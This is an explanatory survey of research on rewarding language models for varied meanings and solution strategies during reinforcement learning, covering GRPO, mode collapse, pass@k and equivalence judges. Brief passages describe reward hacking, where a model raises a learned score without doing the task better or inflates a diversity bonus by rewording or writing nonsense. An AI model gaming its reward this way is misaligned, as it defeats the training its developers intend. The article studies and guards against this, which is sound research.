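# Rewarding language models for distinct meanings and solution methods, using learned equivalence judges

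## Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers, and how responses are scored in groups

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This usually raises accuracy or helpfulness, but it also tends to make the answers less varied, so the model may keep giving the same answer to an open question or using the same method for a mathematics problem. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to counter this narrowing by changing the reward. They use a second model to sort the answers by meaning or method, then give extra credit to good answers that few of the others resemble.

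Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a small example of a narrow model in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to name one shop or website to try first for a new leather wallet, and all four responses they sampled were "Amazon". That answer is fine, but the model could have given others. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Four identical responses suggest that most of the probability was on one answer, but they don't prove much more than that, since a model with a 70% chance of answering "Amazon" would still do so all four times in about a quarter of such trials.

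### Rewards and the group average

Training needs a score for each response. When a program can check the answer, the score is called a *verifiable reward*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual arrangement. For mathematics problems, the model writes its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule checks it. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. In the simplest version, a correct response scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

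A request for a poem or for shopping advice has no answer key, so the score comes from a *reward model*, a network that has learned from examples which responses people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using one for creative writing. A model can find ways to raise a learned score without doing the task any better, which is called "reward hacking". *DeepSeek-R1* kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks for this reason, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The models that sort answers by meaning or method are also learned, so they raise the same concern.

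*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that most of this work builds on, *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, trained an additional network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. It samples a *group* of $G$ complete responses, called *rollouts*, to the same prompt and scores each one. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

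$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises a rollout's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and many versions add a "KL penalty" for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16, while the work on diversity typically uses groups of eight.

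*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ as an illustration. Suppose that five of eight rollouts solve it correctly with the quadratic formula, one solves it correctly by factoring the left side into $(x-2)(x-3)$, and two make a mistake. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each wrong rollout therefore has an advantage of $-0.75/0.433 \approx -1.73$, and each correct one has an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx 0.58$. The factoring solution gets the same advantage as each of the five nearly identical solutions that use the quadratic formula.

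### Why equal rewards favour the common solution

The formula uses only each rollout's reward, not its content. If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, whether the group holds eight copies of one solution or eight different solutions. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the same point for the whole training objective. With a 0/1 reward, the objective is the total probability that the model places on correct responses. A model therefore reaches the maximum of 1 whether it always writes the same correct solution or spreads its probability evenly over every correct solution.

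Indifference by itself would not move the model either way. The push toward the common solution comes from sampling. In the example above, the quadratic formula collects $5 \times 0.58 = 2.9$ units of encouragement and factoring collects 0.58, simply because the formula turned up five times. After the update the formula is more probable still, so the next group will probably contain even more of it. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in their log-ratio at one update:

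$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta \, A^{+} K \, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for a solution, $\eta$ the learning rate, $A^{+}$ the advantage that all correct rollouts share, and $K$ the size of the group. The larger the gap in probability between two solutions, the faster it grows.

Rare solutions often go unsampled. A solution with a probability of 1% has a $1 - 0.99^8$ chance, about 8%, of appearing at least once among eight rollouts. In the other 92% of groups it gets no credit, and its probability falls as the solutions that did appear become more likely. Lochab and colleagues checked each step in a toy setting with three correct outputs, where they could see every probability exactly. Even when the correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO settled on one of them, and which one depended on chance in the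 early samples.

Random sampling does not seem to cause all of this narrowing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the sampling noise and follow the exact gradient of expected reward for a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. The log-ratio of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ its advantage. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so even equally good outcomes diverge if one starts out more likely. They call the resulting collapse inevitable. That seems right about the direction of the drift but is less informative about its speed. With a 0/1 reward and no division by the standard deviation, every correct outcome has the advantage $1 - P$, where $P$ is the model's total chance of being right, so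 the drift weakens as the model approaches full accuracy. The idealised analysis also omits the fact that a real network shares its parameters across thousands of prompts.

Two standard remedies are to reward randomness in the choice of tokens (an "entropy bonus") and to strengthen the KL penalty. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that these can slow the collapse or keep the model close to its starting point, but that neither rewards correct strategies for differing from one another. A *strategy* here means the underlying method of a solution, whatever its wording or notation. For example, a model can increase its entropy bonus by varying how it words the quadratic formula, without using any other method.

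### What pass@k measures

Most papers in this area report a number called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. Draw $n$ samples for a problem, with $n \geq k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

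then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Take $n = 8$, $c = 2$ and $k = 4$. There are 70 ways to pick four samples out of eight, and 15 of them avoid both correct ones, so pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The obvious shortcut is to plug the observed success rate of 25% into $1 - (1 - p)^k$. This gives 0.68, and on average the shortcut comes out too low.

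Chen and colleagues also linked pass@k to diversity in the same paper. They found that larger values of $k$ called for a higher sampling temperature, which makes the draws more random. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that varied samples help when a single success is enough. Later authors took a high pass@k as a sign of variety. Li and colleagues, for instance, use pass@1 to measure quality in mathematics and pass@k to measure diversity.

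The inference is weak. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that the true pass@k for a single problem is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, which depends only on $k$ and the probability $p$ of a correct sample. Two models with the same $p$ therefore have the same pass@k at every $k$, even if one can use only a single method and the other can use ten. Pass@k does reflect how success is spread *across problems*, which is useful to know about a model but is not a count of its strategies. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k = 8$, the first is still at 50% and the second is above 99%.

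Experiments that count strategies directly show that a similar or higher pass@k can accompany fewer distinct strategies. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO. Its pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while its *strategy coverage*, the expected number of distinct strategies among 16 correct samples, fell from 2.30 to 1.79. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) compared two training methods on turning questions into database queries, a task where a program can identify the strategy from the query's structure. The methods reached nearly the same pass@128, 74.8% and 73.7%, but one produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the other 6.2.

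### How much training narrows the output

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers comes from tasks where a program can tell solutions apart without a judge. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph. A program checks whether each response is correct and identifies which solution it gives. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions, so a gain in accuracy does not by itself change the measure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one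 GRPO variant.

The same team tested seven frontier models without further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 responses right, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because there is no earlier checkpoint to compare with.

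For ordinary mathematics, measuring the variety of solutions requires a judge, so the results are less reliable. In *DyJR* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by strategy. The base model used two or more strategies on 78% of the problems before GRPO and 12% after, and the mean number of strategies fell from 2.6 to 1.3. But this count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from the model using fewer methods that don't work. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) sensibly treats moving probability from wrong responses to right ones as successful learning, and counts only concentration among the right ones as collapse. By that standard, the drop from 78% to 12% probably overstates the loss, though the puzzle results suggest that much of it is real.

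Open-ended requests show the same pattern. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, dropped from 5.28 to 2.08. Results are more mixed for token-level randomness, a different quantity. Rath and colleagues found that GRPO reduced it in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO increased it in two larger models.

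### Sorting the responses, then paying for difference

Because GRPO already samples responses in groups, it can be modified to counter this narrowing. Before advantages are computed, an *equivalence judge* sorts the eight rollouts into *clusters* with the same meaning or the same strategy. The judge may be a small classifier trained for the purpose or a large language model following a prompt, and it is meant to ignore differences in wording, notation or layout. The training program then bases each response's advantage on both its quality and how few others share its cluster. In the quadratic example, the five uses of the formula would form one cluster and the factoring solution would stand alone, so factoring would receive a larger advantage than each of the five. The wrong rollouts would gain nothing by being unusual. Li and colleagues multiply the quality reward by a score for difference,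 while Hu and colleagues shrink the advantage of rollouts in large clusters. After training with Li and colleagues' reward, the model that had answered "Amazon" four times suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

Earlier forms of this idea appeared in evolutionary computation. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley described in 2011, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier candidates. Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divide the space of possible behaviours into cells and keep the best solution found in each. Moussa and colleagues note that in the classical versions of these methods, a person had to design the description of behaviour by hand for every new domain. The equivalence judge replaces this manual work.

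## What makes two answers or two solutions the same

An equivalence judge needs a rule for deciding when two responses are the same. Researchers have counted responses as the same when they share wording, meaning or strategy. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" differ in wording but not in meaning. In mathematics, two solutions can have the same meaning but use different strategies. Every correct solution of $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ ends with the roots 2 and 3. Someone who wants to know how to solve such equations might still learn a lot from a second solution that uses a different method, but someone who only wants the roots would learn nothing from it.

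### Same meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used the Paris example to explain a problem with measuring a language model's confidence. A model that splits its probability between those two sentences is not uncertain about the answer, but a measure based on token probabilities would count it as uncertain.

They solved this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread. They defined two answers as having the same meaning if each *entails* the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. The question counts as part of each answer, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" On its own, "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing. They gave each pair of answers to a small classifier in both orders. The classifier labeled each order as entailment, contradiction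 or neutral, and the two answers went into the same class only if both labels were "entailment".

They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each class $c$ and computed the *semantic entropy* for a question $x$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

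Kuhn and colleagues treated a wide range of meanings across a model's answers as a sign that the model was likely to be wrong. On trivia questions, their largest model gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers in ten attempts when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. This interpretation makes sense for questions with one correct answer, but a request for a story has many good answers, so a high count can be worth rewarding there.

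Mutual entailment works less well for longer responses because one extra detail in either response can make the test fail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logical test with a practical one, in which two responses are different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise they are *functionally equivalent*. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are functionally equivalent, although neither entails the other. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. One of the benchmark's two scores is the number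 of equivalence classes among the sampled responses. This number fell when Li and colleagues trained a model for quality alone.

The definition leaves room for disagreement. In the wallet example, the model that Li and colleagues trained for diversity suggested Bellroy twice, once for its slim designs and once for its range of styles. They call these answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. But the user asked for a single suggestion without the thought process behind it, and would probably have gained little from the second answer.

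Whether a reader gains from a second response can also depend on which response they read first. If one response recommends Bellroy and another recommends both Bellroy and Fossil, a reader of the shorter response gains something from the longer one, but not the other way round. Li and colleagues prompt language-model judges of open-ended responses to decide whether the second response adds substantially new information to the first, so the verdict on this pair could depend on their order. Kuhn and colleagues avoid this problem by treating two answers as the same only if each entails the other.

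### Same strategy

For mathematics, Lee and colleagues define sameness of strategy, which they call "approach", for correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different strategies if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- *Mathematical tools*: the techniques that a solution uses, such as algebra or geometry.
- *Structural definitions*: how a solution sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
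- *Representational viewpoint*: the perspective it takes, for example placing a figure on coordinate axes or reasoning from the figure itself.

Hu and colleagues describe two write-ups of the quadratic formula for $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. One simplifies $\frac{5 \pm \sqrt{25 - 24}}{2}$ step by step, while the other goes straight to $\frac{5 \pm 1}{2}$. Both use the same tool, set-up and viewpoint, so they are one strategy with some surface variation. Factoring relies on a different fact, that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so it seems to use a different tool. Substituting $u = x - \frac{5}{2}$, which turns the equation into $u^2 = \frac{1}{4}$, would change the set-up, and reading the roots off a graph would change the viewpoint.

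Hu and colleagues call factoring a genuinely different path from the formula, but the definition doesn't quite settle whether it is. Both methods are algebra, and the definition's example of different tools is algebra versus geometry. Whether factoring counts as different depends on what "meaningfully" means.

Two of Lee and colleagues' prompts seem to give conflicting instructions for this equation. They used one to select problems with several possible strategies. Its "simplicity rule" requires the judge to count all solutions as one strategy if a problem reduces to writing down and solving one standard equation, such as a quadratic. The other prompt, used to sort solutions into clusters, advises the judge to merge two solutions if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. Such a sentence is hard to write for both the formula and factoring, so a judge following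 this prompt would probably separate them.

The simplicity rule makes sense because a model can't show variety on a problem that allows only one method. To find suitable problems, Lee and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for four strategies per problem and had a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, try each one. They kept a problem if at least three of the strategies led to a correct answer and GPT-5.2 judged them distinct. Only 9 of 1,319 problems (0.7%) passed in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The share was 32.9% in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 48.6% in the harder OlympiadBench. These figures depend partly on what Qwen3-4B could solve, but they suggest that easy mathematics offers few chances to reward different strategies.

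### How fine the comparison should be

A geometry problem shows how much depends on a judge's standard for calling two solutions the same. Triangle $ABC$ has sides $AB = 9$, $BC = 12$ and $AC = 15$, and the bisector of angle $C$ meets $AB$ at $D$. The task is to find $CD$. Lee and colleagues give six correct solutions from a single model, and all six begin by using the fact that the bisector divides $AB$ in the ratio $15:12$ to get $AD = 5$ and $DB = 4$.

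One solution then uses Stewart's theorem, which relates the length of a line from a corner of a triangle to the lengths around it:

$$9\,(CD^2 + 5 \cdot 4) = 15^2 \cdot 4 + 12^2 \cdot 5, \quad \text{so } CD^2 = 160$$

Another works out that $\cos A = \frac{3}{5}$ and applies the law of cosines to the triangle $ACD$:

$$CD^2 = 15^2 + 5^2 - 2 \cdot 15 \cdot 5 \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} = 160$$

The other four put the side lengths into a ready-made formula for the length of a bisector.

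For mathematics, Hu and colleagues instructed the judge to separate solutions only when their overarching strategies are "completely distinct". Differences in sub-steps don't count. The Stewart solution and the cosine solution both divide $AB$ and then calculate $CD$ from known lengths, so the judge would probably group them together under this instruction. Li and colleagues used a finer rule to label training pairs for their mathematics classifier. Under their rule, two solutions also differ if they share a general approach but differ meaningfully in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. The crucial step uses Stewart's theorem in one solution and the law of cosines in the other, so this rule would probably separate them.

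The choice of rule would affect which solutions training rewards. The coarser rule puts all six solutions in one cluster, so none earns extra credit for being rare. The finer rule probably splits them into clusters of four, one and one, so the Stewart and cosine solutions earn extra credit.

Either rule is mathematically reasonable. The usual proof of Stewart's theorem applies the law of cosines twice, and the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so the six solutions differ mainly in how much of the derivation they replace with a named result. But a very coarse rule could fail to reward a useful discovery. The triangle has a right angle at $B$, so Pythagoras' theorem gives $CD^2 = 4^2 + 12^2 = 160$ in one line. None of the six solutions does this, and a judge that merged every calculation after the shared first step would give no extra credit to a solution that did.

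If a judge puts every rollout in its own cluster, or all of them in one, the training signal disappears because no rollout is rarer than another. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that a judge given a simple prompt separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or a final check. In their final prompt, they tell the judge to merge solutions when in doubt.

Even a single prompt may not fix how finely the judge separates solutions. Hu and colleagues ask the judge to state its classification criteria before it sorts each set of solutions, so the criteria can change from one problem to the next. Their physics prompt gives more guidance than their medical one. It includes an instruction to ignore the choice of coordinates and a worked example that treats energy conservation, Newton's second law and the Lagrangian method as three strategies. With the medical prompt, the judge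 has to devise its own classification from whatever similarities seem most fundamental.

### From pairwise verdicts to clusters

Sorting responses into clusters assumes that "the same as" is an *equivalence relation*, meaning that it is reflexive (every response is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). Such a relation divides any set of responses into non-overlapping clusters whose members are all the same as one another.

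A judge that looks at two responses at a time can easily break transitivity, because small differences add up. Take three solutions of the quadratic equation:

- A uses the quadratic formula.
- B completes the square to get $(x - \frac{5}{2})^2 = \frac{1}{4}$ and takes square roots.
- C also completes the square, but then rewrites the equation as a difference of two squares and factors it into $(x-3)(x-2) = 0$.

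A judge could reasonably label A and B the same, since completing the square on a general quadratic gives the formula. It could also label B and C the same, since they share their main step. But it might well label A and C different, because A uses the formula and C factors. No set of clusters agrees with all three verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues sort the responses one at a time, comparing each new one with a randomly chosen member of each existing cluster. The response joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does. Suppose A, B and C arrive in that order. B joins A, and then C joins them if it is compared with B but starts its own cluster if it is compared with A. Over all possible orders, the three solutions end up together a third of the time, C ends up alone a third of the time, and A ends up alone the remaining third. In training, which solution counted as rare,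 if any, would then depend on chance.

The shortcut of checking only one member per cluster goes back to Kuhn and colleagues, who justified it on the grounds that sameness of meaning is transitive. It avoids comparing every pair of responses, of which a group of eight has 28. However, a classifier's outputs about entailment may not be transitive, even though logical entailment is.

Researchers have measured such failures in a related task, where a language model decides which of two responses is better. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines one type of failure as a judge calling A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but not A and C. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looked for cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Across four judge models and summaries of 30 documents, the average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, but the violations were concentrated in a few documents,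 on which some judgments were very unreliable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites an analysis in which ties drove 85–90% of transitivity violations, and more capable judges were not always more consistent. These judges compared quality rather than strategy, so the rates may not carry over. Still, a tie is the closest thing in that task to a verdict of "same", which gives some reason to expect inconsistent verdicts on borderline pairs here too.

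Another option is to show the judge the whole group at once. Hu and colleagues put all eight rollouts in a single query and require the judge to assign each one to exactly one cluster. This guarantees that the judgments are transitive, but the ambiguity remains because the judge still has to choose one cluster for solution B. Lee and colleagues do something similar for sets of up to 64 solutions. Their judge sorts batches of at most eight into clusters, then sorts one representative from each cluster. This second step again assumes that one member can represent its whole cluster.

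### Why text distances are poor substitutes

A formula that measures the distance between two texts would be cheaper than a judge. One common choice counts shared *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If $G(s)$ is the collection of two-word sequences in a solution $s$, the bigram distance is

$$d(s_A, s_B) = 1 - \frac{|G(s_A) \cap G(s_B)|}{|G(s_A) \cup G(s_B)|}$$

Another method compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's content. The cosine distance between two embeddings is small when they point in similar directions.

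These measures have had mixed results even for comparing meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that several standard similarity scores diverged from their human labels. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that, when grouping answers to questions, an embedding method matched human-made groups nearly as well as mutual entailment did on most measures.

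To test the measures on strategy, Lee and colleagues collected human labels for 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 MATH problems. Each problem had two pairs with the same strategy and two with different strategies. Seventeen annotators took part, with two labelling each pair independently. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra, but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the human labels seem unreliable outside algebra.

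Bigram distance and cosine distance were both sometimes large between solutions that used the same method and small between solutions that used different methods. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method with similar notation. By both metrics, the two discriminant solutions were further apart than the pair with different methods.

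One cause is what Lee and colleagues call *shared scaffolding*, the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their strategy. In the triangle problem, all six solutions state the bisector theorem, find the lengths 5 and 4, and reach the same answer, so they differ in only a few lines. To measure scaffolding, the researchers took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions to that problem that also contained it, and averaged these shares. The median across problems was 61.2%, which probably overstates the shared mathematics because the calculation includes ordinary words such as "the". But both metrics were much worse at distinguishing strategies on problems with above-median overlap, as expected if shared scaffolding is a cause.

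The other cause is sensitivity to paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the strategy, for instance by replacing $y = mx + b$ with $mx - y + b = 0$. These local changes alone pushed solutions with the same strategy further apart than original solutions with different strategies. Also changing the overall presentation, for example from wordy to compact, added little distance.

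They then ran a larger ranking test on five metrics: cosine distance, bigram distance, Self-BLEU (another measure of word overlap), the share of distinct equations, and RPD, which uses a language model to break solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. Three base models each wrote 32 solutions per problem, and GPT-5.2 sorted the correct ones by strategy. The researchers drew two sets of four solutions, one covering one more strategy than the other, and checked whether each metric gave the more varied set a higher score, which guessing would get right half the time. They repeated this 500 times per problem and averaged the results over problems.

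| Strategies compared | How the four solutions divide | Pairs with different strategies, out of six | Problems per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against two | 4 against 2+2 | 0 against 4 | 102–178 |
| Two against three | 2+2 against 2+1+1 | 4 against 5 | 92–112 |
| Three against four | 2+1+1 against 1+1+1+1 | 5 against 6 | 57–60 |

All five metrics did well at distinguishing sets of solutions that used one strategy from sets that used two. Their success rates dropped substantially when distinguishing two strategies from three, and three from four. The pattern held with sets of six solutions, with four other embedding models, and on problems from OlympiadBench.

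Lee and colleagues conclude that the metrics detect coarse contrasts but not finer ones. The test's design probably explains part of the drop. Going from one strategy to two adds four pairs with different strategies, while each later step adds only one (third column of the table). A noisy metric that averages over pairs would therefore do worse on the later steps even if it judged every pair equally well. The test also treats GPT-5.2's clusters as correct, although GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on only 85% of pairs.

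Lee and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem with averaging. They compared single pairs to see whether a metric put two solutions with different strategies further apart than two with the same strategy. Success rates were similar to those for one strategy against two, but varied a lot between problems. Cosine distance was the weakest for all three models, and RPD did no better than counting bigrams. Text distances seem to carry some information about strategy, but a reward based on them would also increase when a model reworded the same solution.

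## How equivalence judges are built and how often they are right

Because text distances are sensitive to wording, researchers use a neural network to decide which responses have the same meaning or solution method. Some train a classifier to compare two responses at a time. Others give a general-purpose language model written instructions and show it every response to a prompt at once. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, which can give a bonus to a repeated solution or deny one to a new solution.

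### Classifiers that compare two responses

Li and colleagues built one classifier for open-ended requests and another for mathematics. They trained the first on 1,000 of the human-labelled pairs behind NoveltyBench. Zhang and colleagues had already trained a classifier on these labels, starting from the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, but it could read only 512 tokens, and a single response in Li and colleagues' training runs could be 1,024 tokens long. The replacement starts from ModernBERT-base, a small network for analysing text, and can read 8,192 tokens.

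To compare two responses, the program joins them into one text, with a marker between them and another at the end. The network computes a list of numbers for the final marker, and a last layer turns these numbers into a verdict of "same" or "different". The input leaves out the user's request, so the classifier can only infer what the user wanted from the responses.

On 100 pairs not used in training or tuning, the new classifier matched the human label 78% of the time, and the original classifier 79%. Because the test was so small, the new classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 85%.

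Li and colleagues also prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to judge the same pairs, and both matched the human labels less often. The classifier had learned from 1,000 examples how the annotators judged equivalence. The OpenAI models had no examples in their prompt and were judging something slightly different, whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that a small classifier understands the responses better. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap.

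For mathematics there were no human labels to reuse, so Li and colleagues had a language model produce them. They took problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set, and collected solutions from eight models of different sizes and families. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then labelled pairs of solutions by whether the two used different strategies. They trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an embedding model, to reproduce Llama's labels, and it matched them on 89% of 200 held-out pairs.

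The 89% measures the classifier's agreement with Llama rather than with people. If Llama matched human labels on 85% of pairs, the classifier could match them on anywhere from 74% to 96%, depending on whether its disagreements with Llama added mistakes or corrected Llama's. If those disagreements were independent of Llama's mistakes, the figure would be about 77%. The mathematics classifier may therefore be no more accurate than the open-ended one, despite its higher score.

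### Language models that sort the whole group

Hu and colleagues use existing language models as judges, without further training. They choose a larger model from the same family as the model being trained, because they want stronger reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B judges a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Qwen3-32B judges an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and OLMo-3-32B judges a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The judge reads the full reasoning in all eight rollouts, including the incorrect ones.

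The sorting takes three prompts:

1. The judge states its criteria, sorts the solutions into groups and explains its choices in ordinary prose.
2. A model extracts the groups from this prose. For five solutions, the result might be that group 1 holds solutions 1 and 5, group 2 holds solutions 3 and 4, and group 3 holds solution 2.
3. A model converts the groups into a list with one number per solution, here 1, 3, 2, 2, 1.

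The training program can then count how many rollouts share each number. Only the first prompt requires mathematical judgement, but the other two can also introduce errors. For example, a missing entry in the final list would shift every later label to the preceding solution. The first two prompts include instructions to check the number of solutions carefully, and the third requires a list of exactly the right length, which suggests that miscounting was a concern.

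In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a judge to group rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size. They argue that grouping solutions is usually much easier than solving the problem, so a judge can be useful without being stronger than the model it judges.

This small judge gets a long, specific prompt. Under its instructions, the judge should compare both the overall plan and the technique at each key step, and put two solutions in one cluster only if both match. Wording and final answers don't count, so a solution with an arithmetic slip belongs with correct solutions that use the same method. For each response, the judge writes a brief description of the plan and the technique, then a cluster number.

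The prompt also contains two worked examples. One has seven responses to the problem of finding the smallest $x$ that satisfies $|5x - 1| = |3x + 2|$. Three responses remove the absolute values by considering a plus case and a minus case, one divides the number line into intervals, and one squares both sides, so these five form three clusters. The other two, a guess and a mix of nonsense and computer code, go into "cluster 100", which is reserved for gibberish, guesses and irrelevant text. The program excludes this cluster when it counts strategies, so the model doesn't get credit for variety by writing nonsense.

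Orney and colleagues are probably right that grouping solutions is easier than solving the problem when the methods are as clearly separated as in this example. This is less obvious for other problems, since a problem can have one correct answer but no definite number of strategies. Human annotators often disagreed about whether two geometry solutions shared a strategy, even though every problem had a definite answer.

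There is also little evidence about how large a judge needs to be. Orney and colleagues report no accuracy figure for their judge. Hu and colleagues warn in their limitations section that the judge may put solutions in the wrong clusters, but they don't estimate how often. None of these studies compares a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 72-billion-parameter one on the same human labels.

### Agreement with human labels

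Lee and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.2, on 80 human-labelled pairs, and it matched the reference label on 68 of them (85%). They had developed the prompt on a separate set of problems, so they did not tune it to the test pairs.

They describe this 85% as comparable to the 80% agreement between annotators, but the 85% is the judge's agreement with the final reference labels, so the closer comparison is with how often an annotator matched those labels. The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, and both matched the reference on those. On the other 16 they gave opposite answers and the researchers decided, so exactly one of the two matched. The average annotator therefore matched the reference on $64 + 8 = 72$ pairs, or 90%. By this measure the judge did slightly worse than a typical annotator, although the comparison favours the annotators because their own answers went into the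 reference.

Most of the judge's errors were on disputed pairs. It got 62 of the 64 clear pairs right but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which also reached 85% overall but got 57 of the clear pairs and 11 of the disputed ones right. There are too few disputed pairs to tell which model is better at borderline cases, but the results show that two judges can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

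The choice of judge can change a comparison between training methods. Lee and colleagues used both judges to measure the strategy coverage of five versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one before reinforcement learning and four after. Both judges gave the original model the highest coverage (2.30 with GPT-5.2 and 2.13 with Claude), but they ranked the other four differently. Among these four, a version trained with a bonus for unusual equations ranked first with GPT-5.2 (1.88) and last with Claude (1.71). Both judges seem able to detect a large drop in variety, but a small difference between two methods may depend on which judge is used.

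The 85% is probably also higher than a judge would achieve during training. Before the test, the researchers manually removed solutions with faulty reasoning. They kept a problem only if they could find, among one model's solutions, two pairs that used the same strategy and two pairs that used different strategies. Rollouts in training aren't filtered this way. The 85% figure also doesn't apply to the judge that Lee and colleagues used in training, an open model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they chose because of the cost of GPT-5.2.

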